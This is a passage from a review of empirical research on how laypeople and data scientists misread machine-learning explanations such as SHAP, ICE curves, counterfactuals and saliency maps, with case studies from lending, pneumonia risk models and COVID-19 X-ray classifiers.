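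*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) measured both what people thought they could do with an explanation and how well they did when tested. In its preliminary results, people who saw Shapley explanations, the type that SHAP produces, wrongly thought they had enough information to change an outcome. They also overestimated how well they could generalize to other cases. Counterfactuals helped people act but significantly weakened their ability to generalize, perhaps by drawing attention to the few features that could be changed. The paper warns that a company could use counterfactuals to keep people from noticing the rest of the model.

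People in that study generalized best with a transparent explanation, which shows how the whole algorithm works. This seems to conflict with the 50% that Xuan and colleagues found for model structure. But a whole model is useful only to someone who can follow it, and their participants rated model structure the hardest of the four explanations to understand.

### Nine interviews about a credit score

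In the 2026 study that introduced the term "leaky explanations", Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people for 70 to 90 minutes each, because multiple-choice answers don't show how people reached them. All nine had applied for a credit card, and none had formal training in machine learning. They learned about an applicant called Alex, whose request for a higher credit limit a neural network had scored 31. They saw his SHAP attributions, a counterfactual and his ICE curves, one at a time.

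For each explanation, the interviewer asked four questions:

1. Which three features had the biggest impact on the score?
2. Did the current value of a certain feature raise or lower it?
3. Would increasing that feature raise or lower it?
4. What could Alex change to get a score of 50?

The interviewees had to answer each question using only the explanation in front of them, and say how they reached their answer. None of the explanations is enough to answer all four questions.

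The interviewees generally understood what each explanation showed. When an explanation didn't contain the answer to a question, they rarely said so and usually inferred an answer from an assumption about how the explanation worked. The table shows how many interviewees made each unsupported inference.

| Explanation | What they inferred | How many | What they assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | The effect of increasing a feature | 4 | A feature's contribution shows what would happen if the feature changed |
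| SHAP | What Alex should change | 3 | The signs of the contributions show which way to change the features |
| Counterfactual | The most important features | 7 | The features that have to change matter most |
| Counterfactual | Whether a current value helped or hurt | 4 | A feature that has to rise must have lowered the score |
| Counterfactual | The effect of increasing a feature | 1 | The effect continues in the same direction |
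| ICE curves | The most important features | 9 | The size or shape of a curve shows the feature's importance |
| ICE curves | Whether a current value helped or hurt | 6 | The curve's position at the current value shows the feature's contribution |
| ICE curves | What would happen to other applicants | 9 | Other applicants' curves have the same trends and slopes |

One interviewee noticed that three features had contributed negatively and concluded that their values were low and should go up. This would be wrong for a feature such as the number of recent credit inquiries. A person with many inquiries gets a negative contribution because the number is high, and increasing it lowers her score further.

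Another interviewee thought that the on-time payment rate had affected the score most because its curve was the steepest. The loan applicant's explanations show why this doesn't follow. Her curve for balance is steeper than her curve for income, yet income accounted for more of her shortfall because it was much further from the average. The slope shows how the score would respond to a change, while the attribution also depends on how far her current value is from the average.

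Such mistakes are easy to make, and Xuan and colleagues may have made one themselves. They say ICE curves can answer the question about what Alex could change, and their interviewees answered it by adding up the effects of changing several features. This works only if the features don't interact. Suppose the loan applicant takes a job that pays $10,000 less and saves another $6,000. Her curves show a loss of 5 points for income and a gain of 12 for balance, which would take her from 43 to 50. Under the bank's formula with the extra term, she would score 44. The model that scored Alex was a neural network, which can contain such interactions.

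The questions may have encouraged some of the errors. An interviewer who asks which three features had the biggest impact implies that there is an answer, and it takes some confidence to say there isn't. But this can't account for all the errors. In the 316-person experiment that followed, people who saw only the explanation could answer "cannot tell", yet they recognized only 28.7% of the unanswerable questions for SHAP and 16.4% for ICE curves.

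### How explanations leak

The word "leaky" comes from software development. Programmers use abstractions, which are simplified interfaces that let them use a component without knowing how it works. An abstraction leaks when they need to know how the component works after all.

The applicant can learn from an ICE curve whether a higher balance would raise her score without knowing how the bank produced the curve. But the curve doesn't show which feature counted most against her. To recognize this, she needs to know that the program varied one feature, held the others fixed and didn't measure how much her current balance had contributed, and none of that is visible in the curve. According to Xuan and colleagues, a person in this position fills in the missing details with her own assumptions, and her answer then seems to come from the explanation.

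On this account, the same explanation can leak for one question and be adequate for another. This complicates Bove and colleagues' distinction between system-specific and user-specific failures. The curve is correct and the applicant's question is sensible, so the failure comes from using the curve to answer that question.

The account fits the interviews well but has weaknesses. People gave their reasons after answering, and may have thought of some only because the interviewer asked. Nine interviews can't show how common each assumption is. The account could also accommodate any unsupported inference, so it would be more useful if it predicted which ones people will make. The table suggests a possible rule, since in most rows interviewees took the most noticeable thing about an explanation, such as a steep curve or a minus sign, and used it to answer whatever question they had.

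### Why more explanations did not correct the errors

If people misread an explanation because it lacks the information they want, giving them that information should help. Xuan and colleagues tried this in two ways. First, they showed interviewees all three explanations on one screen. Together, the explanations contained the answers to all four questions. Interviewees went through the questions again and said which explanation they had used for each.

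Many participants relied on their favorite explanation for several questions and used the others to confirm what they already thought. One ranked the features by their ICE curves, and when the SHAP values seemed to agree, she took this as evidence that her method was valid. Another inferred from an ICE curve that the number of loans had helped Alex's score. He saw that the counterfactual did not change this feature and took that as further support. A third could not make sense of the SHAP values and ignored them.

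Two explanations can agree by coincidence. If the loan applicant's balance had been further below average, it would have had both the steeper curve and the larger attribution. Someone who mistook steepness for importance would then have had no reason to reconsider.

The researchers then let the interviewees question a chatbot. It used a language model to work out what a person wanted to know and choose a suitable explanation method, which ordinary software then ran on the credit model. People no longer had to find the right explanation themselves, but several kept their earlier interpretations. One still thought the features in the counterfactual were the important ones, even after reading the SHAP attributions. Another asked why she couldn't get the ranking from ICE curves and said she would rather use them, since they showed both Alex's current position and the effect of changes. An interviewee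 who had been studying Alex's attributions was confused when a ranking for the whole model had a different order.

Xuan and colleagues argue that answering a question and correcting a misreading are separate tasks. The chatbot gave an appropriate explanation but did not point out that the earlier one could not have answered the question, so people had no reason to give up the assumption that had misled them. The confused interviewee had noticed something important, but nobody told her that two rankings can differ because one concerns Alex and the other concerns everybody.

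All nine interviewees studied each explanation on its own before seeing them together, so the interviews don't show whether a dashboard would mislead people who had not already formed an opinion.

### Data scientists

*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, concludes that experts usually gain more from explanations than novices do. It cites a study in which novices were also more prone to illusory satisfaction. But data scientists also misread explanations.

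In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six worked with a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature and can be read directly. The other five worked with SHAP plots of a more complex model.

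The researchers had deliberately put errors into the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as a careless programmer might do to fill in missing values, and this made the predictions spike at 38. Four of the 11 data scientists questioned the spike. Three noticed that education appeared twice under different names, three questioned the arbitrary categories for working hours, and one noticed that several job categories were duplicates. In total, they made 11 of a possible 44 detections, although the questions directed them to the affected features and any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as a detection.

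Even so, they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One said that the age of 38 seemed to have the strongest positive influence on income and, though unsure why, decided that this made sense. Others trusted SHAP because it was popular and publicly available.

They were much better at recognizing two broader limits. Ten of the 11 doubted whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today, and eight recognized that explanations of 20 misclassified people were not enough to work out how to improve the model. Data scientists meet both problems in their ordinary work, whether or not they use explanations.

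Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. About half saw plots in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not significantly more likely to mention suspicions about it or significantly less likely to consider it ready for use. Across the whole survey, only 18% rated the model's readiness low and 14% were neutral. Few participants could accurately describe what the plots showed, although everyone had access to a tutorial.

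The willingness to use the model is weaker evidence of misreading than it seems. Both models were right about 90% of the time, and some participants based their ratings on the performance figures or their own experience, so they may have ignored the explanations without misunderstanding them. The inability to describe the plots is more troubling because it suggests that many participants couldn't have used the explanations properly if they had tried.

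GAM users read the plots more accurately than SHAP users and found the task less demanding. They were also more skeptical of the model when the names were rearranged. This supports Rudin's preference for models that people can read directly. However, the two groups saw different kinds of plots, so plot design may explain some of the difference.

Explanation methods may also not work as experts expect. Collaris and colleagues (2022) studied what data scientists expect of local feature importance and found, according to Xuan and colleagues, that these expectations can conflict with the methods' assumptions. For instance, a data scientist might reasonably expect a feature the model doesn't use to get no credit, but the conditional version of SHAP can give it some.

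Experts also disagree about what a SHAP plot is good for. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require of explanations under European data-protection law, one participant thought SHAP made the model understandable, while two thought it could mislead people. Others found the plots uninformative or too difficult. One pointed out that customers might be able to contest a decision even if they didn't understand the explanation, because they would know where to ask further questions.

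### Does an explanation help at all?

Most of these studies compare people who all saw some explanation, so they don't show whether people would have done better without one. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with a control group that had no explanation tools. In it, 119 machine-learning practitioners analyzed data on the passengers of the *Titanic* and answered questions about the data and a model that predicted who survived. Two other groups had fixed plots, from a GAM or from SHAP, and two had interactive tools for exploring the data and the model.

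People with fixed plots spent about a fifth as much time on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Kaur and colleagues explain this by bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. Their example is a 37-year-old first-class passenger whom the model predicts will survive, and they ask which change would reverse the prediction. Lowering her fare to $10 would, but raising her age to 70 wouldn't, because she is in first class. Raising her age still seems plausible because older passengers were less likely to survive, so someone who finds that answer in a plot of age has little reason to keep looking.

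People who used interactive tools also settled for inaccurate answers, although the researchers had hoped the tools would make them think harder. They found the work more demanding and the tools less usable. Prior experience with machine learning didn't stop people from settling for inaccurate answers, but skeptical or less confident people tended to answer more accurately.

The control group had to do its own analysis, and the extra time it spent may account for much of its advantage, so these results don't necessarily mean that the plots contained misleading information. The distinction may not matter to a company, though, since people often use explanation tools to save time.

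The most recent study in this line of work, *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), also used the *Titanic* data and shares one author with both earlier studies. It compared 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists who explored the data with SHAP and then answered ten questions. The novices got 80.9% right and the experts 74.2%, and both groups' confidence was around 6 out of 7. According to Naqvi and colleagues, the novices studied the SHAP plots thoroughly, while the experts looked at them selectively to test ideas they already had.

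A gap of 6.7 points is about what chance alone would produce in groups this small, where individual scores typically vary by 17 points. The study therefore doesn't show that novices read explanations better than experts, but it also doesn't support the idea that expertise is enough to prevent errors. It also revealed a problem with recruiting participants online. In a first round, 400 people scored high on a test of AI knowledge, but interviews showed that most of them knew much less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study. Naqvi and colleagues discarded that round and recruited again through universities, professional groups and personal contacts.

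## Experiments on telling people about limits and training data

Neither expertise nor extra explanations reliably stopped people from reading too much into an explanation. A more direct remedy is to tell them what an explanation can't show. Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, to do this after their interviewees kept their misreadings even with the right explanation in front of them.

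### A chatbot that discloses limits

The design borrows from research on teaching. Students often keep a misconception after reading the correct account. They are more likely to give it up if the text also states the misconception and explains why it is wrong.

Suppose the loan applicant is looking at her attribution of −5 for income and asks whether a raise would help. The Navigator works in four steps:

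1. It identifies what she wants to know, which is how her score would change if her income rose.
2. It compares this with an entry in a knowledge base that the researchers wrote. The entry covers what the explanation is for, how the software computes it, and which conclusions don't follow from it.
3. It replies that the attribution can't answer her question, because the method compares her with an average applicant and doesn't test what happens when her income changes.
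4. It displays an explanation that does contain the answer, such as her ICE curve for income, along with the reason for choosing it.

The chatbot would have answered her directly if the attribution had been enough. As in the interviews, ordinary software does the calculations instead of the chatbot's language model. This reduces the risk of invented numbers.

Xuan and colleagues tested the Navigator on 316 people, 71% of whom reported less than moderate familiarity with AI. Each person saw either SHAP attributions (called feature importance in the study) or ICE curves, and was placed in one of three groups. The first group got only the explanation and a brief note on what it communicates. The second could also question a restricted chatbot that stopped after the third step, and the third used the full Navigator. The chatbot users explored explanations for two sample applicants and had to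 ask at least five questions about each.

Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without using the chatbot. The explanation contained the answers to four of the questions. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Explanation only | Limits disclosed | Limits disclosed, complementary explanation added |
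|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Feature importance, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

Every difference in the first two rows is statistically significant. On answerable questions about ICE curves, people who had used the full Navigator did 13.4 points better than people who had seen only the explanation. (Xuan and colleagues also report accuracy over all ten questions, but for two of the feature-importance groups those figures are 4 to 5 points higher than the separate ones imply.)

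The Navigator group could distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, as its members got 80.4% of the answerable questions right. If the chatbot had simply taught them to answer "cannot tell" to 66% of the questions, regardless of content, they would have got at most 34% of the answerable ones right.

They may still have learned this by rote. The test asked the same five kinds of question about both applicants, and the page that introduced the chatbot suggested similar questions, such as whether the explanation showed the most important factors for all applicants. A person could remember that ICE curves don't rank features without understanding why, and then fail to recognize a kind of unsupported inference she had never discussed. Remembering the rule would still protect her from one of the most common mistakes.

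Some of the chatbot users' advantage over the explanation-only groups may also come from their instructions and extra time. Only chatbot users read that their goal was to identify what they could and could not infer from the explanation, and they spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others. Comparing the two chatbot conditions is fairer, because people in both had the same instruction and spent similar amounts of time. The full Navigator was ahead by 16.0 points for feature importance and by 26.3 for ICE curves.

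This gap is surprising, because the test was about the original explanation, and a second explanation doesn't change what the first one shows. Xuan and colleagues suggest that people who have seen an actual ranking of features can more easily see that an ICE curve doesn't contain one. That is plausible, but no group received complementary explanations without the disclosures, so the experiment can't show how much the disclosures contributed to the Navigator's results. Xuan and colleagues left this condition out because it had failed in their interviews. However, the interviewees already had opinions to defend, while the online participants hadn't yet answered any questions about the explanation.

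The chatbot chose a suitable tool for 83 of 100 sampled questions, so a more accurate chatbot might have helped more. People who had used the full version minutes earlier still missed more than a third of the limits.

The participants were mostly laypeople judging fictional applicants, and they took the test immediately afterwards. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about data scientists, what people remember a month later, or what they do when their own loan is at stake. It also left out counterfactuals, which is unfortunate because a rejected applicant may well act on one.

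### Describing the training data

The Navigator's disclosures covered explanation methods, but someone given an explanation also needs to know what data the model learned from. Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, designed an explanation that describes only the training data. They adapted it from datasheets, which Gebru and colleagues had proposed as documentation for developers, to suit the people who use a system.

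Their version consists of questions and answers in five categories: collection, demographics, recommended uses, potential issues and general information. A reader can look up, for example, how many people the data cover or who labeled the images. In a first study with 17 people, more than half had not known that machine-learning systems could be unfair. One reasoned that computers are accurate and so should be fair. Anik and Bunt dropped questions about who had created, funded and maintained the dataset, because people understood the answers but didn't find them useful.

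In the main study, 27 people read explanations for four hypothetical systems. Two explanations described data with obvious problems, including small samples and skewed demographics, and the other two described fairly balanced data.

| Median rating | Data with problems | Balanced data | Range of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 26.5 | 31 | 6 to 42 |
| Fairness of the system | 17.5 | 22.5 | 4 to 28 |
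| Comfort with the system | 4 | 5 | 1 to 7 |

All three differences are statistically significant, and people with training in machine learning did not differ significantly from the others. However, the problematic data always belonged to the systems for bail decisions and facial expressions, and the balanced data to those for university admissions and speech recognition, so people may simply be warier of a program that recommends who gets bail. Even when the data had problems, the median ratings for trust and fairness stayed slightly above the middle of their scales, so people were not distrustful on the whole.

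The interviews provide better evidence that people used the information. Twenty-two participants said their trust depended on what the explanations contained, and 18 named demographics as the most influential part. One looked for people from his own country and reasoned that a system trained on very few of them might not work for him. Another liked the company's openness about a 3.7% margin of error but considered that figure unacceptable for facial recognition.

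The other five said that the mere presence of an explanation increased their trust, because they saw it as an effort to be transparent. Since everyone received explanations, the study doesn't show whether the explanations raised or lowered trust overall. It also can't show whether people trusted the right systems, because the systems didn't exist.

Three of the experts said they couldn't judge fairness without also knowing which factors the system used. Some experts doubted that the public would understand the explanations, but only one participant reported any difficulty, which was with the English.

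### Whether people notice a skewed dataset

Anik and Bunt's participants saw demographic statistics in charts, and some said that biases stood out immediately. People who see examples of the data instead may not notice its flaws. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), by Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar, tested this in three online experiments with 769 people. Participants saw a prototype that supposedly recognized emotions, along with photographs from its training data.

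According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, the happy faces in the first experiment were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. A system trained on such photographs could learn to treat race as a sign of emotion. In the second experiment, some participants saw only white faces, both happy and sad. The third experiment compared five arrangements of faces, including one in which race and emotion were unrelated, and had equal numbers of Black and white participants.

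Most participants did not report any bias. Black participants were more likely to report it, particularly when all the unhappy faces were Black. People usually suspected a problem only when they saw the system make more mistakes about Black faces than about white ones.

Sundar was surprised that people missed a pattern that was "staring them in the face". But the researchers had asked whether the system treated racial groups equally. A person could say yes because she hadn't noticed that all the sad faces were Black, or because she had noticed but didn't realize this would affect the system's answers. A chart would help her notice the pattern in the first case, but in the second she would need an explanation of how models learn.

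Accurately labeled training data can also reassure people too much. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, showed 430 people a sample of faces with labels that were either accurate or partly wrong. Accurate labels made the training data seem more credible, which increased trust in the system. The effect disappeared when people saw the system perform worse for one racial group.

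It is reasonable to trust a system more if its training labels are accurate, because a model trained on wrong labels will learn wrong answers. But people can't tell from the labels' accuracy whether the system will work equally well for everybody, because a perfectly labeled dataset can contain only white faces. People who never see the system's errors broken down by race have no reason to revise their first impression.

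### Trust junk

Completely irrelevant information can also reassure people. To show how strong this effect can be, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, made a deliberately terrible model. It used a real dataset of 20,000 candidates from the 1990s to predict whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. The model predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass.

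The model was right 93.7% of the time, while a program that predicted a pass for everybody would have been right 94.8% of the time. The two differ only in their predictions about Black men, so the model's lower accuracy implies that most of the Black men in the data had passed. Someone who knew both figures and the model's rule could work this out, but participants learned at most the first figure.

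The term "trust junk" comes from earlier work by Wall and colleagues, who used it for visualizations that increase trust without having any meaningful connection to the model or its data. Correll and colleagues gave three groups of 27 or 28 people increasing amounts of it:

- The baseline group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction, and basic information about the model's origins, including the prestigious university where computer scientists had supposedly developed it.
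- The second group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy.
- The third group saw all of this, along with charts comparing the candidate's features with the training data and short profiles of three similar candidates.

The information was correct, but Correll and colleagues had chosen it to mislead. The charts covered all the features in the dataset, which suggested that the model used them all. The profiles gave the similar candidates' actual exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped to hide that the model failed every Black man.

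Across eight candidates, people in the third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. They also wrongly followed it more often (in 89.3% of errors, compared with 75.3%). Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the baseline group. The group given only the accuracy statistics scored 20.1, which was not significantly different from either.

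The results for fairness are less consistent. The baseline group gave the model an average of 3.9 out of 7 for racial fairness, while both other groups gave it 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. In their written comments, 12 of the 28 people in the baseline group mentioned problems with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody correctly described how the model worked, and only three came close.

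Correll and colleagues gave no group the facts that would have exposed the model as discriminatory, such as how much it relied on race, so these results don't mean that all information about training data is reassuring. The study also can't show whether the charts or the profiles increased trust, because the third group received both together. It does show that people can become more willing to accept a discriminatory model without reading anything false. The charts and profiles may have seemed like evidence that somebody had checked the model, as the presence of an explanation did for five of Anik and Bunt's participants.

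### Explanations and disclosures of bias

A company could instead tell people directly that its model is biased. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) compared the effects of such disclosures with those of explanations. The 350 participants used a model biased against women to help them predict whether applicants for small loans would repay on time.

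The model was biased either directly, by using the applicant's gender (a protected feature), or indirectly, by using the applicant's university. University was a proxy, meaning a feature that carries information about a protected one, because some of the universities were women's colleges. Goyal and colleagues added both features to real loan records so they could control how strongly university was related to gender and how strongly gender was related to repayment.

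Each person judged ten applicants, read a disclosure and judged ten more. Everyone learned that the model had predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. The disclosure also gave the 80% rule from American anti-discrimination practice, under which a disadvantaged group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the advantaged group's. Some of the people whose model used the applicant's university also saw a chart of which colleges were associated with women. About three-fifths of the participants saw explanations throughout, as bars showing how each feature had influenced the prediction.

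The table lists the statistically significant effects. Decisions count as fairer if people's predictions of on-time repayment for women came closer to those for men.

| Comparison | Recognition of unfairness, direct bias | Recognition of unfairness, indirect bias | Decisions, direct bias | Decisions, indirect bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations against none, before any disclosure | Better | No effect | Less fair | Less fair |
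| After disclosure of the bias, without explanations | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| After disclosure of the bias and the proxy, without explanations | Not applicable | Better | Not applicable | No effect |
| After disclosure of the bias, with explanations | No effect | Better | No effect | Fairer |
| After disclosure of the bias and the proxy, with explanations | Not applicable | Better | Not applicable | Fairer |

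The most worrying result is in the first row. When the model used gender openly, people who saw explanations were more likely to recognize that it was unfair, yet they also accepted fewer women. Participants' comments suggest how this can happen. People who saw no explanations relied on their own opinions of the universities, and one had never heard of Kenyon College. Some who saw explanations adopted the model's view, including one who wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

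One participant suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but didn't know how to find discrimination in the charts. Telling people about the bias also didn't make their decisions fairer unless they had explanations, even if they had learned about the proxy. Without explanations, they knew that the model was unfair to women from certain colleges but couldn't tell which predictions the bias had changed. An explanation showed them how heavily the college had counted against a particular woman, so they could discount it.

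The disclosures mainly undid harm that the explanations had caused. People who saw both recognized the unfairness more often than people who saw neither, but they did not make significantly fairer decisions. If the company wanted only fairer decisions, this experiment would give it no reason to add explanations or disclosures.

Everyone received some disclosure between the two sets of applicants, so practice could account for part of the change. It can't account for all of it, because people without explanations had the same practice and their decisions did not become significantly fairer. The measure of fairness also complicates the result. Goyal and colleagues had assigned genders so that women in the data were less likely to repay on time, to imitate a history of discrimination. Accepting more women therefore made people's predictions slightly less accurate, by about one percentage point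 where the bias was indirect. Whether that loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on why the women in such records had repaid less often, which people could not learn from the explanations or the disclosures.

### Stating what follows from a fact

In these experiments, disclosure helped people when they could work out what the disclosed fact meant for the judgment they had to make. Telling people that a model was biased against women helped them make decisions once they could also see how much an applicant's college had counted against the applicant. Telling people that a model was 93.7% accurate didn't help, because no one told them that always predicting a pass would be more accurate.

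Facts about training data are especially hard to interpret without help. Several of Anik and Bunt's participants looked for balanced demographics, and one expert wanted equal numbers of men and women, but equal numbers don't guarantee fair treatment. Suppose a bank's records contain 5,000 men and 5,000 women, and that for years its staff wrongly recorded many of the women's payments as late. A model trained on these records would learn to rate women as bad risks, even though a chart of the demographics would show a perfect balance. A model may also work well for a group that makes up only 5% of the records, if income and savings predict repayment in the same way for everyone. The chart can show a possible problem, but confirming it requires testing the model's errors for each group.

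To inform a self-employed applicant, a bank should tell her that nine-tenths of its records are about salaried people and, if its tests show this, that the model wrongly refuses self-employed applicants twice as often as salaried ones. From the second fact she learns that the limitation affects people like her, which gives her grounds to ask for a human review. If the bank hasn't done the tests, it should say that it doesn't know how well the model works for her.

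None of these experiments gave two groups the same fact and told only one of them what followed from it. The trust-junk study could test this with a small change. One group would read that the model was 93.7% accurate, and another would also read that a program predicting a pass for everyone would be more accurate. If the second group trusted the model no less than the first, leaving out that comparison would not be the main problem.

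Companies also have a reason to leave out the consequences. In the Navigator experiment, people who learned the limits of a feature-importance explanation but got no complementary explanation rated it less detailed than people who never heard about its limits did. An expert in Anik and Bunt's first study advised against listing a dataset's known issues because people would complain whether or not the system was fair.

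## Cases from medicine and criminal justice

Most of these experiments used invented applicants or systems. But people have also misread, or nearly misread, models built from the records of real patients and defendants, because they needed a fact that wasn't in the explanation.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one method produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying.

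Pneumonia patients with asthma are at much higher risk without hospital care, but someone who took this rule as a medical fact would conclude that they could safely go home. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

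The rule described the records correctly, and its predictions would have stayed accurate as long as hospitals kept treating asthma patients this way. It would have failed once hospitals used it to decide whom to treat. Suppose 20 in 100 asthma patients would die if sent home, but only 5 in 100 die after intensive care, compared with 11 in 100 of all pneumonia patients. A model trained on the records estimates the next asthma patient's risk of death at 5%. The hospital sends her home because of this low estimate, and her risk rises to 20%.

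The reader needed to know how hospitals had treated these patients. The dataset that Caruana and colleagues later reanalyzed describes 14,199 patients by 46 features, such as age, temperature and chest X-ray findings, but none of the features records treatment. The experts relied on two facts that were not in the rule. They knew that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia, which made them suspicious of the rule. They also knew about the intensive care these patients received, which explained the pattern and why it would probably appear in other hospitals' records too.

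Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset, a network gave a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight. They could have corrected the network for asthma too, but they could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, it might have learned that pregnant women were at low risk because they, like asthma patients, received aggressive treatment.

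Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a generalized additive model on the data, with ten extra terms for pairs of features. The model was readable and, in this case, also slightly more accurate than a random forest. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower risk, and they suspect that these patients too had received earlier or more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk about the same work, the 1990s network had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had noticed because the rule-based system contained no such rules. Reading one model can therefore reveal some, but not necessarily all, of what another has learned from the same data.

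Some of the curves in the new model are also easy to misread. The heart-rate curve hardly changes between rates of 40 and 120, but no patient had a recorded rate in this range, so the model had no data to learn from there. For 91% of patients the records contained a zero, which apparently meant that the rate was normal or that nobody had measured it. A person who saw only the curve could not discover this and might conclude that differences in heart rate within this range don't matter.

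The experts caught the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew, so they could have missed a false pattern that fitted their expectations. The model's risk curve for age jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect changes in people's activity or insurance due to retirement, and that the second may reflect doctors treating patients over 85 differently. They add that the second jump may be an artifact, and they warn against interpreting the curves causally.

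Recognizing an error is also easier than repairing it. If a hospital deletes the asthma term, the model predicts the same risk for an asthma patient as for an otherwise identical patient without asthma, which is still too low. Experts can change the term so that asthma raises the risk, but they can't determine by how much from records of patients who received intensive care.

### X-rays from different hospitals

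Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what they had learned. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays taken from scientific publications and websites, and the negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

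DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), his department at the University of Washington, that a physician would generally expect a positive result to be based on signs of disease in the image. The networks did well on new images from the same sources, but they lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The drop was no smaller for simpler models, and it remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19.

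Saliency maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also frequently marked the letters that label the left or right side of the body, as well as arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The style of the letters differed between the two sources. A highlighted mark is weak evidence that a network relies on it, as the watermark experiment showed, so DeGrave and colleagues tested the letters directly by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of nearly 280 for the positive one. At most four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had a larger effect.

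This experiment is better evidence than the saliency maps. DeGrave and colleagues claim that their saliency method is guaranteed to assign importance to important pixels and none to unimportant ones, but, like SHAP, it can assign zero attribution to a feature that affects the output.

To interpret a positive result correctly, a doctor would have needed to know that the positive and negative training images came from different places. A map of one patient's X-ray can't show this. Janizek told the Allen School that a system might appear to behave well on a few X-rays, and that the problems become clear only over many images. A doctor who gets one map per patient would have trouble noticing them.

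Testing a network in another hospital will not always expose a shortcut either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could predict a patient's sex from X-rays taken at new hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network that relied partly on sex would keep some of its accuracy without detecting any disease. Taking all the training images from one region didn't solve the problem, since networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the other dataset. This may be because the positive images came from several hospitals and the negative ones from a single hospital, and the two groups covered different periods.

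A heat map may look right even when the network has learned to use the wrong features. Ghassemi, Oakden‐Rayner and Beam (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2021) discuss a case in which a network classified a patient as having pneumonia and the heat map highlighted much of one quadrant of a lung. A doctor could see which area had influenced the classification, but not whether the network had responded to a cloudy area, the border of the heart or a texture produced by the imaging equipment. Ghassemi and colleagues argue that people tend to assume the network used the feature they would have used themselves.

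*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) reports that positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A network could detect these differences in the lungs as well as in the rest of the image, so one that relied on them might produce a heat map that a radiologist would find reassuring.

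DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanations should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Ghassemi and colleagues caution against requiring them and favor rigorous testing on data from both the original source and elsewhere. The two groups have different users in mind. DeGrave and colleagues were auditing the networks, so they could look at many maps and edit the images to check their suspicions. Ghassemi and colleagues are concerned with a doctor who must decide about one patient. Their case against relying on heat maps is strong for that doctor, but testing can also give false reassurance, because some shortcuts carry over to new hospitals.

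Comparing patients within subgroups can expose some of these shortcuts. In 2026, researchers at the University of Warwick examined models that predict genetic features of tumors, using more than 8,000 patient samples from four types of cancer. ecancer's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning rather than detecting true biology* gives the example of BRAF gene mutations, which often occur with microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair. A model may learn this combination instead of detecting the mutation itself. CLP Magazine reports that accuracy fell substantially within subgroups such as tumors that all had the instability. A pathologist therefore cannot infer from a model's high overall accuracy that the mutation has a visible signature of its own.

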